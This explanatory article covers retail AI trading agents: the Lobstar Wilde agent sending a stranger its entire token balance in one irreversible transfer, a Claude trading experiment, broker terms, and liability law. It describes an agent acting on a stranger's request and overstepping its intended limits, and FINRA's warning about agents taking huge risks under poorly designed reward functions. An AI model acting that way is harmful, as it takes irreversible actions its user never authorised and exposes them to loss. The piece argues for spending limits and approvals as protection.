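A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step, then carries it out through tools such as a brokerage account or a cryptocurrency wallet. These agents raise a different problem because they receive both the user's instructions and strangers' messages as text, and can mistake a stranger's message for an instruction from the user.

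Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created an agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026. According to the consumer finance site Finder, he gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The agent had an account on X and could trade on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. It also held about 5% of the supply of LOBSTAR, a joke currency named after it, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

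On 22 February, three days after the AI agent Lobstar Wilde went live, an X user jokingly asked it for four SOL, Solana's main currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent was supposed to send a small gift of 52,439 LOBSTAR tokens. Instead, it sent its entire LOBSTAR balance, more than 52 million tokens, in a single irreversible transaction.

The amount was about a thousand times too large. This could have resulted from a misplaced decimal point or from software that failed to track the balance, and the published accounts do not establish which it was. The same error could have happened with any recipient. Agreeing to give a stranger money was a separate weakness that would have cost only a few hundred dollars if the amount had been right.

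Headlines put the loss at about $250,000, or £185,000, which was the number of tokens multiplied by their price just before the recipient sold. The recipient sold most of them quickly and got much less, because few people were waiting to buy. Many small cryptocurrencies trade against a pool that holds both the token and something more valuable. In the most common design, ignoring fees:

money received = money in the pool × tokens sold / (tokens already in the pool + tokens sold)

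In a hypothetical pool of 10 million tokens and $50,000, each token costs half a cent, so 50 million tokens are worth $250,000 on paper. Selling them all into the pool would bring in only $41,667, and no sale could bring in more than the $50,000 the pool holds. Headline values for cryptocurrency losses therefore have the same weakness as the market values of the 2010 flash crash.

The publicity then attracted buyers, and LOBSTAR's total market value passed £8 million within a day. On paper, 5% of that would be £400,000, more than twice what the tokens were worth when Lobstar Wilde sent them. Pash's own cash loss may have been small, because Lobstar Wilde sent tokens rather than the $50,000 that Pash had supplied.

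This was clearly a malfunction, unlike K1's one-day loss. Finder seems wrong to argue that the precautions it recommends to investors, such as spending limits and manual approval, would not have stopped a mistake that happened in seconds. These precautions offer protection that telling a language model to make no mistakes does not. A $500 transfer limit on the wallet would have blocked this transfer however fast the agent acted, and a request for Pash's approval would have held it until he replied.

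### How retail trading agents have performed

There is little evidence on profits, and most of it comes from the people running the agents. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes the experience of Jake Nesler, a Pennsylvania software engineer. He spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's Claude how he judged risk and chose trades, then gave it $100,000 of simulated money.

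In its first week, the agent decided against buying Nvidia shares after they rose on the company's results, which Nesler estimated saved him $10,000. It lost money on a series of other trades. Later it returned about 7% over 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500. At times it was down as much as 22%.

A lead of 2.5 percentage points in one month is very weak evidence of skill when the swings are that large. If the portfolio's daily moves had a standard deviation of 3%, its monthly returns would vary by about 14 points by chance alone. It would then take more than ten years of such monthly leads to be reasonably confident that the agent was better than the index. Simulated trading also leaves out the effect of the agent's own orders on prices, though that matters less for a small account trading shares of large companies.

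Some of the risk came from Nesler, who repeatedly pushed the agent toward riskier trades. On its own, it tended to choose large, stable companies, perhaps because language models are trained on a lot of cautious financial advice. A 22% fall is not a malfunction when the investor has asked for riskier trades.

Nesler also gave the agent about $30 of real money on Kalshi, where people bet on events. It did badly on sports but won about 60% of its bets on the price range of Bitcoin, and still eventually lost everything. Winning most bets is not enough, because the price matters too. A typical contract pays $1 if the prediction comes true and nothing if it does not, so before fees:

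average profit per contract = chance of winning − price paid

If a winning contract pays $1, an agent that wins 60% of the time will on average make 10 cents per contract when it pays 50 cents and lose 10 cents when it pays 70. Nesler's prices are not public, so it is unclear whether he lost his $30 this way. A run of bad luck can also empty a small account even when the bets are good.

Larger claims are harder to believe. One post on X, with 4.7 million views, claimed a 5,860% return in two days on Polymarket, another prediction market. An account run by an AI agent later called the figures impossible. Other posts led readers to malware. Jay Malavia, who co-founded a company that makes trading software for prediction markets, said that anyone with a profitable bot has good reason not to share it, because others would copy its trades until they stopped working. Quant funds had a related problem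 in August 2007, when too many of them held the same shares.

Exchanges earn more when customers trade more, whether or not those customers make money, and bots trade frequently. Polymarket, OKX, Bybit and Kraken have all made it easier for agents to place trades.

### Who pays under the brokers' terms

Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents, or ways to connect them, for ordinary customers in 2026. Finder reviewed the published terms and found that all five companies' terms leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The details below come from Finder's summary.

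| Service | What the terms make the customer responsible for | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All trades the agent makes | Separate account, notice of each trade, can disconnect at any time |
| Public | Suitability of the strategy and accuracy of the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (through Composer) | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
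| Coinbase for Agents | Their own trading | Separate sub-account, limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | Their own trading | Registered adviser, customer approves every action |
| Webull | Checking orders and watching positions | None of the separate sub-accounts that some rivals use |

These safeguards differ more than the terms on liability do. If a customer puts $1,000 in a separate account that cannot borrow, the agent can lose at most $1,000. An agent connected to a main account could put a retirement fund at risk. Customers at Public approve an agent once, which protects them much less than approving each action would. But a customer who approves dozens of trades a day may soon stop reading them, as some hospital staff did with sepsis alerts.

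Robinhood's support staff can compare the instruction a customer gave with what the agent did. If a customer told an agent to sell half of her technology shares and it sold all of them, the comparison would show the mistake, but she would still bear any loss under the terms. If the shares rose by 10% before she could buy them back, she would have no claim under those terms for the gain she missed.

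The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets go missing. It does not cover bad investment advice or shares that fall in value. It also does not cover an AI agent's mistaken purchase at a solvent broker, because no assets are missing.

### What courts and regulators have said

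Terms of service may not settle every case, particularly if a company has exaggerated what its product can do. K1's investor based his claim on what Tyndaris had told him, and a customer could make the same argument if a broker had promised that its agent could not overspend. Simmons & Simmons therefore advise managers to describe plainly how a system works, how they tested it and how far people supervise it. They doubt that a court would accept that a manager is not responsible because the computer decided independently.

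A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a fare discount after travelling, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible, according to Collyer Bristow. The ruling is less helpful to customers who choose an outside agent and connect it to a broker themselves, because the broker can say that the agent was not its own.

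Mistaken trades are harder still to resolve, since the legal outcome often depends on what the other party knew. The Singapore case between Quoine and B2C2 concerned 13 cryptocurrency trades made at badly wrong prices after a technical fault cut a trading platform off from outside market data. According to the law firm HFW, the human error behind the trades was easier to trace because the software followed fixed rules. The trial judge considered what the programmer knew when writing the relevant code. That approach may not work for an agent that chooses its own trades, because its programmer may have had no particular trade in mind.

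According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group with government backing, considers existing English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI and expects judges to adapt established rules case by case. That is plausible, but it requires cases to reach judgment, and the one between Tyndaris and Li did not.

FINRA named autonomous agents as a leading concern in its 2026 report and warned about poorly designed reward functions, the scores that a system tries to maximize. For instance, an agent scored only on its return over the next month may take huge risks because the score leaves out the danger of a later crash. FINRA expects firms to supervise these tools and manage the risks of the underlying models. Its rules apply to any technology, but it did not write them with customers' own trading agents in mind.

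In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an AI agent makes the decision, and whether a broker keeps its usual duties when another company's AI places the trade. The SEC had not publicly replied when Finder published its review.

The Market Access Rule covers share orders from an agent, but its limits are much too large to protect one household. If an agent misreads an instruction and spends a customer's entire $5,000 on one large company's shares at the market price, the order will pass.
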